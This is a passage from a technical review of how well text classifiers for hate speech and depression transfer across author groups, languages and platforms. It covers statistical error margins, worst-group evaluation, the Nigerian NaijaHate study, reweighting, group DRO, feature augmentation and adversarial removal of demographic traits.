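An accuracy of 80% on 200 posts has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. For the difference between two groups with 200 posts each, the margin is 7.8 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 3,100 posts per group. Recall has a wider margin because it depends only on posts in the class being detected. With 31 hateful tweets, as in the Kenyan part of HateDay, a recall of 80% would have a margin of about 14 points.

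Transfer loss is easier to measure than group difficulty because both classifiers label the same posts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, 60 are labeled correctly only by the local classifier and 40 only by the outside classifier. The transfer loss is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 posts and were both near 80%, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points.

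These formulas treat every post as independent, which is wrong when several come from one author. If a classifier misreads one of somebody's sarcastic posts, it will probably misread others. With m posts per author and a correlation of ρ between the errors on them, the effective number of posts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If posts by the same author have a correlation of 0.2, 200 posts by 20 authors give about as much information as 71 independent posts, and the margin of error grows from 5.5 to 9.3 points. Researchers can draw authors at random with replacement, keep all posts by each author drawn, recalculate the score, and repeat the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores forms a confidence interval that accounts for several posts coming from the same author.

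Scores can also vary between training runs because of a different random start or sample. *When Does Hate Transfer?* averages five runs, which typically differed by less than a point. The variation can be far larger with little training data. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, continued training a detector on 500 English tweets from another dataset. In three runs, its macro-F1 on the original test set was 0.25, 0.37 and 0.69.

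The more groups a study compares, the more gaps will appear by chance. If the groups don't really differ, an average of one in 20 comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, made three comparisons per model and tested each at the 1.67% level, a third of the usual 5%.

### Which errors to compare

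An average can hide a poor result for a small group. Suppose men wrote 90% of the test posts and women wrote the rest. One classifier scores 85% on men and 65% on women, while another scores 80% and 75%. The first has the better average, 83% against 79.5%, but the second has the better worst-group score (the lowest score of any group), 75% against 65%.

The worst-group score is misleading when there are many small groups, because one of them will score low by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, and each group has 200 test posts, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 76%. The worst group may also just be the one with the least reliable labels, and retraining the classifier won't fix the labels.

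A classifier can also be equally accurate for different groups while its errors affect them very differently. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive.

| | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 92% |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 92% |

The false-negative rate, the share of abusive posts missed, is 60% for A and 20% for B. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts flagged, is 2.2% for A and 6.7% for B. People attacked in posts by group A get less protection, while authors in group B have more of their harmless posts flagged. Reporting both rates shows both problems, and unlike precision and F1, these rates don't change just because abuse is rarer in one group. The equalized-odds standard requires both rates to be the same in every group.

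Comparing these rates with AUC can help locate the problem. If AUC is equally high in both groups but the error rates differ, the classifier ranks posts well and the threshold is probably wrong for one group. If AUC falls, the ranking is worse, and no shared threshold will fix it.

Pall and Yadav observed both problems in mental-health classifiers. They trained models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. AUC was above 0.98 on posts from the original collection, but between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter, excluding a model that had already learned from the Reddit data. Rescaling the models' probabilities for each platform removed 88% of the calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) but hardly changed AUC.

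The collections differed in labels and post length as well as platform. The Reddit and Twitter collections had emotion labels, which the researchers converted by treating sadness as depression and anger as stress. Posts averaged 118 words in the original collection, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. But the difficulty of the new test sets can't explain the whole drop. After further training on a tenth of each set, the models' AUC on the rest rose by an average of 0.216, more than half of what they had lost. At least that much of the drop was transfer loss, although the models may have recovered part of it by learning the new labels.

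### Shortcuts that inflate depression scores

A high score within one dataset can come from a confounder, which correlates with the label in that dataset but isn't a sign of the illness. Suppose women make up 80% of the depressed users and 20% of an equally large control group. A classifier that detects only gender, and labels every woman depressed and every man not depressed, will be 80% accurate. Testing it on women alone reveals the problem, because it labels them all depressed.

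Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across social-media platforms. They found that performance dropped substantially between platforms, and that several confounders could lead researchers to overestimate how well the classifiers work. Their published code lists five collections, two from Twitter and three from Reddit.

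*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) summarises the factors that Harrigian's team examined. Two are sample size and the balance between depressed and control users. Two others concern time. A classifier can pick up on the events and slang of a particular year if the data cover different periods, and it can also become outdated between training and use. The last is self-disclosure. Many collections identify depressed users by a statement such as "I was just diagnosed with depression", and people who announce a diagnosis may talk about mental health more than other depressed people.

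*Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* reports that relying on such statements tends to make classifiers learn what open discussion of mental health looks like instead of subtler signs of depression. These classifiers can still score well on a test set built the same way, so the paper uses one with labels from a survey. The review *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* found that very few studies test on an independent dataset or platform.

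Even two collections from the same platform can differ enough to cause a large drop. Nguyen and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on TRT, a Reddit collection in which the depressed users are members of r/depression. They tested it on two other Reddit collections, eRisk and RSDD, in which the depressed users are those who reported a diagnosis.

| Test collection | AUC | F1 for depressed users |
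|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| eRisk | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| RSDD | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Base rates explain little of the drop, because depressed users make up a similar share of each collection (8% to 13%). On eRisk, the main problem seems to be the threshold, because another of the team's classifiers ranked users about as well, with nearly the same AUC (0.85), but had a much higher F1 (0.41).

The ranking itself was poor on RSDD. An earlier classifier trained on RSDD reached an F1 of 0.51. If we use that as the within-group score, about 0.31 of the 0.60 drop comes from difficulty and about 0.29 from transfer loss. This split is rough because the earlier classifier was a different type of model.

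### Separating the dataset from the language

When posts in another language also come from another dataset, either the language or the dataset can cause a drop. Ren and colleagues separated the two causes by testing on a dataset that includes the training language. They trained a multilingual BERT model on OLID, a collection of English posts labelled as offensive or not, and tested it without further training on English, French and Arabic posts from another collection, MLMA.

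Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, 0.431 on MLMA's English posts, 0.366 on the French and 0.254 on the Arabic. Since only the dataset changes between the two English tests, Ren and colleagues call that drop the dataset effect and any further drop the language effect:

dataset effect = 0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

language effect (French) = 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065

language effect (Arabic) = 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

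By this calculation, the dataset accounts for 85% of the total drop for French and 67% for Arabic. Ren and colleagues attribute the dataset effect mainly to different labelling standards. OLID focuses on direct insults and profanity, while MLMA was built by searching for words about identity and includes much indirect hostility. The team also treated every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a post labelled only "fearful" counted as offensive.

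However, these are all visible drops, so they mix transfer loss with difficulty. Ren and colleagues also continued training the model on half of MLMA, in all three languages, with some OLID posts mixed in. The resulting scores can serve as approximate within-group scores for roughly separating transfer loss from difficulty.

| MLMA posts | Trained on OLID only | Also trained on MLMA | Difficulty | Transfer loss |
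|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.431 | 0.538 | 0.257 | 0.107 |
| French | 0.366 | 0.637 | 0.158 | 0.271 |
| Arabic | 0.254 | 0.679 | 0.116 | 0.425 |

Most of the drop on English posts now appears to come from difficulty. The transfer loss is 0.107 for English posts. It is 0.164 higher for French and 0.318 higher for Arabic, and both increases exceed the English loss, so language seems to matter much more than the original subtraction suggests. The split is only approximate because the further-trained model had more data and the scores come from a single run.

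The mix of labels also distorts the original subtraction. Only 11.8% of the English test posts were inoffensive, compared with 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic. A detector that caught half of the offensive posts and wrongly flagged a fifth of the others would have a macro-F1 of 0.47 with the English mix and 0.57 with the Arabic one. The difference in mix could therefore have hidden part of the language effect. The model also barely worked on the new data, since labelling every post offensive would have scored higher in all three languages (0.47 in English, 0.44 in French and 0.42 in Arabic).

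Ren and colleagues conclude that label balance is the main influence on transfer between languages, because languages with more inoffensive posts gained more from further training. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three languages, and Arabic, which gained the most, also started from the lowest score.

The same method could separate the effect of country from that of the dataset. Researchers could take a classifier trained on American tweets and test it on new English tweets from the United States and Nigeria, with the same annotators labelling both sets. The drop on the new American tweets would measure the effect of the dataset, and any further drop on the Nigerian tweets would measure the effect of country. To keep the difficulty of the tweets from affecting either figure, they would also need to train a classifier of equal size on each new set.

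## Reducing the drop with more or better balanced data

The most direct way to reduce a transfer loss is to train the classifier on posts by the group it does badly on. If the posts are labelled, the classifier learns how that group's words relate to the labels. It can at least learn how the group writes from unlabelled posts, which cost far less. NaijaHate, the study of Nigerian tweets from the opening section, measured what each kind of post adds.

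### The Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria, then drew two random samples of 100 million each. They took training tweets from one and test tweets from the other. Three people from a group of four Nigerians of different ethnic backgrounds labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 90% of tweets.

The 4,012 training tweets came from two kinds of search. The keyword search described earlier supplied 1,607, including random tweets that mention each community, so that the classifier wouldn't treat a community's name as a sign of hate. For the other 2,405, the team trained a classifier on the labels they had, ran it on the 100 million tweets, labelled 100 of the highest-scoring tweets, and retrained. They did this 25 times. The second search found hate that the keyword list would have missed. Of its hateful tweets,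 72.5% contained none of the listed words, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

The three test sets were held-out tweets from the training samples, the 1,965 tweets that several detectors had ranked as most suspicious, and a random sample of 29,999 tweets, of which 49 were hateful.

Averaged over the models, average precision was 74% on the held-out tweets, 82% on the top-ranked ones and 21% on the random ones. The held-out tweets, which are the usual kind of test set, therefore overstated performance more than threefold compared with the random ones, although the order of the models was much the same on both.

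The rarity of hateful tweets can by itself produce a gap this large. At one threshold, the best classifiers flagged 1% of the random tweets and caught 60% of the hateful ones, so only about one flag in ten was correct. With the same recall and false-positive rate, 97% of flags would be correct in a sample where 30% of tweets were hateful.

### What local labels and local pretraining each add

Further pretraining continues a language model's original training on a new group's unlabelled posts. The model learns to predict hidden words in those posts from the remaining words. Tonneau and colleagues did this with XLM-R to make NaijaXLM-T. They trained one version on the full set of 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets and another on 198 million, the same number used for XLM-T, which other researchers had made by further pretraining XLM-R on tweets in many languages.

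The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Language model | Labelled posts for fine-tuning | Top-ranked tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | HateXplain (American) | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | Nigerian, protests and an election | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| XLM-T | Nigerian, hate against Fulani herders | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| NaijaXLM-T, 198 million tweets | NaijaHate | 90.2 | 33.1 |
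| NaijaXLM-T, 2.2 billion tweets | NaijaHate | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 88.5 | 34.0 |

On random tweets, XLM-T scored 22 points higher when trained on NaijaHate's labels instead of the American ones. Replacing XLM-T with a version of NaijaXLM-T pretrained on the same number of tweets added another 11 points. Pretraining on eleven times as many unlabelled tweets added less than one point more, so a group can benefit from further pretraining without supplying billions of posts.

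Local labels weren't enough when they covered only one kind of hate. The classifier trained on hate against Fulani herders did poorly on other kinds, such as misogyny. Nigerian pretraining wasn't essential either. BERTweet did as well as NaijaXLM-T without it, perhaps because most Nigerian tweets are in English. But when Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned both models only on keyword-sampled tweets, NaijaXLM-T did significantly better, so further pretraining may matter most when the labelled posts lack variety. The team didn't fine-tune NaijaXLM-T on American labels, so the results don't show how much pretraining would help a group with no labels.

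### How many tweets moderators would have to read

No threshold gave the best model both a precision and a recall above 50%, so Tonneau and colleagues considered using it to choose tweets for human review. The share of all tweets that moderators must read is

share reviewed = recall × base rate / precision

Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. At a base rate of 0.16%, roughly 1,470 of these would be hateful. Reading the top 1%, or 9,200 tweets, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. At 100 tweets an hour, that would take 92 hours, or a day's work for about 12 people.

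Reading 10% of tweets would raise recall only from 60% to 76%, which means reading about 350 more tweets for each additional hateful one found. These figures are rough because the test set had only 49 hateful tweets, so the 60% recall has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hate for most of the languages and countries in HateDay. In a later moderation study, they found that two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes. Moderators can therefore prevent more harm by also prioritizing tweets that are spreading. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, for the eight languages together, preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, while finding 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6%.

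### Later results for Nigeria and other African countries

Later tests of NaijaXLM-T gave conflicting results. It clearly beat Perspective on HateDay's Nigerian tweets. In the 2026 moderation study, however, Perspective ranked first among the trained detectors with an average precision of only 0.05, so NaijaXLM-T can't have scored higher than that.

The most likely reason is that HateDay partly shared NaijaHate's definition of hate, which includes negative stereotypes and unfounded criticism of a minority, while the later study followed Twitter's policy. If this explanation is right, some of the 22 points gained from local labels came from learning the project's definition of hate rather than how Nigerians write. The same four people labelled both the training and the test tweets.

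The model has still been useful for finding people who repeatedly post hate. For a field experiment, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) used it to select users who had posted, shared or liked at least two tweets with a hate score above 0.9 and a likely ethnic target. In a manual check of 50 of these users, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The check did not measure how many such users the model missed.

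Further pretraining has also helped in other African languages. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) continued training an African-language model on social-media text and tested it on hate speech in 15 languages. The average score rose from 64.5 to 68.9, with gains in 12 languages. Scores rose from 82.8 to 88.1 for Igbo and from 64.9 to 67.6 for Nigerian Pidgin, but fell slightly for Hausa, from 81.6 to 80.8.

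The Yoruba score rose from 53.4 to 77.9, which is more than a third of the total gain. That rise may not be reliable, because another round of pretraining, on text from an emotion dataset, brought the score back down to 54.8. Without Yoruba, the average gain is 3.0 points.

### Three ways to spend a labelling budget

Suppose a classifier does badly on a group missing from its training data, and the team can pay for a few thousand labels. The team could label posts from that group, label equal numbers of posts from every group, or label the posts for which the current classifier's predictions are least certain.

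Adding training posts from the missing group is the best-supported way to reduce the drop. NaijaHate's 4,012 tweets made a large difference, as did local labels in GENDIS. For most of the classifiers that Williams and colleagues adapted, 125 to 500 new tweets were enough.

A few labelled examples may not be enough. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, tested SetFit with different numbers of labelled examples. Average macro-F1 rose from 37 with no examples to 43 with five and 53 with 20, but in Yoruba it fell from 48 to 34 with five examples, then rose to 57 with 20. For languages with very few hateful examples, such as Yoruba, *AfriHate* suggests that prompting a large language model may detect hate better than fine-tuning a smaller one.

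Random sampling can almost exclude a small group. The YouTube collection behind GENDIS contains about 1.6 billion comments from Indian channels, 85 million from Kenyan ones and 80 million from Nigerian ones. A random sample would be about 90% Indian, so Koch and colleagues labelled the same number of comments from each country.

Equal numbers are a sensible default if every group matters equally, but they aren't always best. Under the scaling relation described earlier, the lowest average loss comes from giving each group a number of labels proportional to

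(s_g × σ_g²)^(1 / (1 + a))

where s_g is the group's share of the posts the classifier will handle. If women write 10% of those posts, a is 0.5 and σ² is the same for both genders, women should get about 19% of the labels. A team that cares only about average performance should therefore still label almost twice women's share, though not half.

Estimating these constants takes many training results. *Representation Matters* (2021) used 1,240, from different training sets, for one pair of groups. Alloula and colleagues suggest balancing only the groups that are far apart by their distance measure, which takes less work. When they adapted two large models for chest X-rays, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of image raised accuracy by about three points. They also warn that people could misuse such results to justify spending less on data from marginalised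 groups.

**Uncertainty sampling** picks the posts the classifier is least sure about, those with scores near 0.5, because labeling these should improve the classifier most. Tonneau and colleagues instead used certainty sampling, which picks the posts the classifier rates most likely to be hateful. Training on these tweets gave significantly better results than training on the same number of keyword-sampled tweets with the same mix of labels. This supports using a classifier to help choose posts, but it isn't evidence for choosing the least certain ones.

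Certainty sampling has two advantages when hate is rare and the group is new. It finds enough hate to learn from, whereas 4,012 random Nigerian tweets would contain only about six hateful ones. It also finds harmless tweets that the classifier scores as clearly hateful, such as a Hausa greeting that the American detector scored highly and uncertainty sampling would have missed. Neither method reliably finds hateful tweets that the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Finding those requires random or keyword samples, and the test set should be random in any case.

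### Reweighting and subsampling

A team that can't label more posts can change how much the existing ones count. With n posts from G groups, of which n_g come from group g, reweighting multiplies the loss on each of that group's posts by

w_g = n / (G × n_g)

The training loss then becomes the plain average of the group losses:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

With 900 posts by men and 100 by women, each post by a man gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 900) = 0.56 and each post by a woman gets a weight of 5. Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding 800 of the men's posts.

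Reweighting keeps all the posts, but relying heavily on a few of them makes the result less stable. A common measure of this is the effective number of posts, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 in the example. If losses vary equally in both groups, the 1,000 weighted posts estimate the balanced average about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones would, compared with the 200 that subsampling leaves.

Both methods can also balance combinations of group and label. This matters if, for instance, the training set contains many harmless posts by women but hardly any abusive ones.

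### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights by how badly the classifier is doing on each group, not by the group's size. It looks for the model settings θ that make the worst group's loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

In the version that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps. The first increases the weights of groups with high losses:

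new q_g = q_g × e^(η × R_g) / Σ_h (q_h × e^(η × R_h))

The second adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss:

new θ = θ − α × Σ_g (q_g × ∇R_g(θ))

Here η controls how fast the weights move, α controls how much the model changes, and ∇R_g is the direction in which the loss on group g rises fastest.

Suppose men and women both start with a weight of 0.5, the loss is 0.2 on men's posts and 0.6 on women's, and η is 1.

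| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| e^loss | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Old weight × e^loss | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| New weight, after dividing by the sum of 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The next change to the model counts women's average loss 1.5 times as much as men's. If the losses stayed the same, another update would raise the weight on women's loss to 0.69. If women's loss fell below men's, that weight would start to decrease.

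This can go wrong if a group's loss is high for a reason that training can't fix, such as inconsistent labels. The group's weight keeps growing until the classifier learns almost entirely from that group. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring groups hardly improved when they made up more of the training data, so a group with a high loss may not benefit from more weight.

### Does robust optimisation beat simple balancing?

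*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared subsampling and reweighting with leading, more elaborate methods on standard image and text tests. The two simple methods achieved about the same worst-group accuracy as the best of the others, trained faster and had no additional settings to tune.

More recent methods have improved on this only slightly. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) weighted each training example according to its estimated effect on performance on the groups. They reported the best worst-group accuracy on two text datasets, Civil Comments and MultiNLI, and beat group DRO while using fewer group labels. But across all four of their datasets, including two image datasets, their method was on average only one percentage point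 better than the much simpler method of retraining just the model's final layer on balanced data.

None of these text results are about author groups. The groups in Civil Comments depend on whom a comment mentions, and MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The depression study by Aguirre and colleagues did balance author groups, but the largest group lost much more performance than the smallest gained.

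### What balancing can't fix

Balancing by group requires knowing each author's group, and errors in that information make balancing less effective. If software assigns 88% of each gender's posts correctly in the example of the 900 posts by men and 100 by women, it labels 196 posts as women's, of which only 88 are. Giving the two labelled groups equal weight then raises women's true share of the total weight from 10% to 23%, not to the intended 50%.

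Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models and much less during training. A team with little money might therefore do best to get reliable group labels for a small tuning set, then use that set to pick the model with the highest score on its worst-performing group.

Reducing errors for one group can also increase errors for another. In the earlier example of a word that men and women use differently, reweighting and group DRO would both switch the learned label from negative to positive, because that lowers the worst group's error from 80% to 70%. But if men write 90% of posts, the switch raises the overall error from 35% to 65%. It is an improvement if the aim is to protect the worst-off group, but not if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible.

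Weights only change the importance of posts already in the training set, so a classifier cannot learn Hausa from American posts, however they are weighted. If a group has no labelled posts, n_g is zero, its weight is undefined, and group DRO cannot compute a loss for that group.

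## Reducing the drop by changing the model

Reweighting changes how much each training post counts, but the model still learns a single rule for all groups. Other model designs can separate patterns shared by all groups from those specific to one. Some of these designs require each author's group only during training, while others also require it for every new post, which makes them more flexible but more intrusive.

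### A copy of every feature for each group

Feature augmentation gives a classifier one general copy of each feature and one further copy for each group. Hal Daumé III proposed it in 2007 for adapting classifiers to new kinds of text, and Huang and Paul used it for groups of authors. If F is a post's list of word counts, a post by a woman becomes [F, F, 0] and a post by a man becomes [F, 0, F]. With just two features, "great" and "weakness", a post that contains each word once looks like this:

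| Author | General copy | Women's copy | Men's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Man | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a woman's post, the total weight of a word is its general weight plus its women's weight. Suppose "great" should count +2 for both genders, while "weakness" should count +1 for women and −1 for men. Many combinations of weights give these totals, but training usually penalises large weights by adding up their squares. If a is the total a word needs in women's posts and b the total it needs in men's, the cheapest combination has a general weight of

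g = (a + b) / 3

For "great", this gives a general weight of 4/3, and each group's copy adds the remaining 2/3. For "weakness", the general weight is 0 and the whole effect is in the group copies.

Huang and Paul use only the general copy for new posts, so they don't need to know who wrote the posts. In the example, "great" then keeps two thirds of its effect, while "weakness", which men and women use differently, has none. If only women used a word in training and it needed a total weight of +2, the general and women's copies would each get a weight of +1, so the word would still have some effect in a man's post.

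Huang and Paul tested the method on four datasets. One contains tweets labelled by whether the author had received a flu vaccine, and the others contain Amazon music reviews, Yelp hotel reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews labelled by sentiment. Scores are weighted F1, which weights each class by how common it is. With separate copies for men and women, a word-count classifier's score rose from 0.793 to 0.809 on the music reviews and by 0.008 on each kind of Yelp review, but fell from 0.866 to 0.814 on the flu tweets.

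### Gender gaps in seven languages

*Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification* (Huang, 2022) extended feature augmentation to neural networks. The model has a general part, a part for women and a part for men, and a mask sets the output of the part that doesn't match the author's gender to zero. For new posts, the model uses only the general part.

The experiment used hate speech tweets from the multilingual Twitter collection described earlier and reviews from the website Trustpilot. Huang measured the gap by adding up how far each gender's false-positive and false-negative rates were from the overall rates. With two genders, each overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so the gap equals the difference in their false-positive rates plus the difference in their false-negative rates. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent and the gap in percentage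 points for BERT, without and with feature augmentation.

| Data | Macro-F1, without | Macro-F1, with | Gap, without | Gap, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, English | 84.3 | 84.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Hate speech, Spanish | 65.9 | 73.8 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| Hate speech, Italian | 57.1 | 67.2 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Hate speech, Portuguese | 70.1 | 74.8 | 19.9 | 9.0 |
| Reviews, English | 93.3 | 93.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
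| Reviews, French | 91.6 | 91.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Reviews, German | 91.2 | 91.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Reviews, Danish | 94.0 | 93.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The gap shrank in all eight rows, with little loss in macro-F1. The large improvement in Portuguese is weak evidence because the test set has only about 185 tweets, roughly 41 of them hateful. If men wrote 18 of those 41, one more missed tweet would raise their false-negative rate by more than five points. The review results are more reliable because even the smallest review test set has over 11,000 texts, but those gaps were small before the change.

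Huang also tried masking gendered words in the text. With BERT, this narrowed the gap on English hate speech from 4.9 to 3.7 points but widened it on Italian from 12.9 to 23.2. This may be because the gap concerns the author's gender, and gendered words mostly reveal whom a tweet is about.

### Hiding the group from the model

Adversarial training is meant to stop a model from storing the author's group. An encoder turns each post into a list of numbers, and two classifiers use that list. One predicts the label, such as hateful or not hateful, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the author's group. The adversary learns to predict the group as accurately as possible, while the encoder learns to produce numbers that make the group hard to predict and the label easy to predict.

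A gradient reversal layer makes it possible to do all this at once. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, and passes the numbers on unchanged. When training sends corrections back from the adversary, the layer multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder. The encoder's settings θ therefore change like this:

new θ = θ − α × (∇L_label − λ × ∇L_group)

L_label and L_group are the losses of the two classifiers, and ∇ and α mean the same as in group DRO. Suppose that raising one setting would increase the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the group loss at a rate of 0.5. Training for the label alone would lower the setting. With λ = 1, the combined rate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the setting, which makes predictions of the label slightly worse but makes the group harder to guess.

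If posts by men and women produce similar numbers, a rule learned from one gender is more likely to work for the other. But adversarial training can remove information the classifier needs for words that the two genders use differently. In terms of the Ben-David bound, adversarial training shrinks the divergence but may raise the error of the best joint classifier. In Huang's comparison, for example, adversarial training on Spanish hate speech reduced the gender gap of an older type of neural network from 25.9 to 12.0 points, but its macro-F1 fell from 65.3% to 54.6%.

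### The parts of NUFA

Huang and Paul built NUFA (neural user factor adaptation), a model that combines adversarial training with separate parts for each author trait. It can adapt to the author's gender, age (over 30 or not), country (the United States or elsewhere) and region of the United States.

The model first uses a shared table to convert each word into a list of 200 numbers. Several networks called Bi-LSTMs then process the post word by word in both directions, each keeping a running summary. One network is used only to predict the label, each trait has its own network, and another is shared by all the predictions. K traits therefore require K + 2 networks, or six for all four traits.

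The label classifier receives the summaries from the label network and the shared network. Each trait classifier receives the summaries from its own network and the shared network, and its gradients pass back through a gradient reversal layer. The shared network lets each task use what is learned from the others, while the separate networks can store information that only one task needs.

Training minimises the sum of all the losses:

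L = L_doc + Σ α_k × L_k

L_doc is the loss for the label, L_k is the loss for predicting trait k, and α_k is the weight given to that trait. Huang and Paul set α to 0.1 when adapting to a single trait. When adapting to all four traits, they got the best results by making α_k proportional to how well a simple classifier could predict the trait from text, so that traits with more influence on writing counted more. To classify a new post, NUFA uses only the word table, the label network, the shared network and the label classifier, so it needs no information about the author.

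| Method | Flu tweets | Music | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier without adaptation | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| Plain Bi-LSTM | 0.869 | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Feature augmentation, four traits | 0.806 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.869 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, gender | 0.864 | 0.832 | 0.813 | 0.855 |
| NUFA, gender | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.881 |
| NUFA, four traits | 0.901 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.885 |

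NUFA with four traits had the highest weighted F1 on three datasets, beating the best unadapted classifier by 0.022 on flu tweets and 0.059 on music reviews. On hotel reviews, it scored slightly below a classifier using simple word counts. Ordinary adversarial training, which has no separate networks for the traits, did worse than a plain Bi-LSTM on every dataset except music reviews.

Huang and Paul split the posts at random, so these overall gains are not evidence that NUFA works on an unseen group. They also report only averages over all authors, so we can't tell which groups benefited.

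It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from knowing the authors' traits. NUFA is larger than the plain Bi-LSTM and trains on additional tasks, which can improve scores for other reasons. The adversarial part was very weak. Huang and Paul set the strength of the reversal to 0.01 and the importance of a single trait to 0.1, so the reversed corrections should have reached the shared network at about a thousandth of their normal strength. Removing adversarial training from the gender version lowered scores by only 0.002 to 0.013. Retraining NUFA with the traits shuffled among authors would be a better test, because only the link between authors and their traits would change.

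Huang and Paul inferred gender and age from profile photos, using software that agreed with human judgements 88% of the time for gender but only 68% for age. Errors in these inferred traits may have weakened the training, but they couldn't distort the scores, because NUFA doesn't use traits when it classifies the test posts.

### Borrowing group labels from another task

Most labelled datasets don't record anything about the authors. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, therefore tried to reduce the gap on one task with group labels from another. They used a penalty for unequal errors, based on a number called ε:

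ε = the largest value of |ln(rate in one group / rate in another)|

The rates are the shares of posts with a given true label that receive each predicted label. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of abusive posts by women and 60% of those by men. The ratio of the detection rates is 1.33, and the ratio of the miss rates, 20% and 40%, is 2. If no other ratio is larger, ε is ln 2, or 0.69. A value of 0 means that each rate is the same across groups.

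Aguirre and Dredze trained one encoder on two tasks at once and applied the penalty only to the task with known groups. The penalty also changes how the shared encoder represents posts for the other task.

In one test, the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the groups were Black and white authors, with race inferred from dialect and location. In the other, the task was to predict the sentiment of Trustpilot reviews by authors whose gender and age were known. The table shows the results for the tweets.

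| Training | F1 | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets only, no penalty | 76.4 | 0.33 |
| Tweets only, with the penalty | 76.5 | 0.28 |
| Tweets and reviews, penalty on the reviews | 76.3 | 0.23 |
| Tweets and hospital deaths, penalty on the deaths | 75.8 | 0.25 |

On the reviews, the largest ratio between the two groups' rates fell from about 1.39 to 1.26, with almost no loss in F1. The method can also combine traits that no single dataset records together. When one review task supplied gender and another supplied age, ε for review sentiment across the four combinations of gender and age fell from 0.95 to 0.58.

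Surprisingly, training a model to predict deaths from hospital notes, with a penalty based on patients' gender, reduced a racial gap in tweet sentiment classification. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the penalty makes the encoder's representations more general. But they chose the unpenalised model with the best F1 on tuning data, and the penalised model with the lowest ε among those that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's performance. Choosing by ε could lower it even if the penalty had no effect. It also requires group labels for the target task, though only for the tuning data, which is where Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most.

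In the team's results on HateXplain, ε fell from 1.58 to 0.80, but the groups are the people the posts target, so the results are not evidence about authors.

### Traits that survive their removal

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training hides the author's group. They trained encoders to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. They then trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

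| Task | Trait | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

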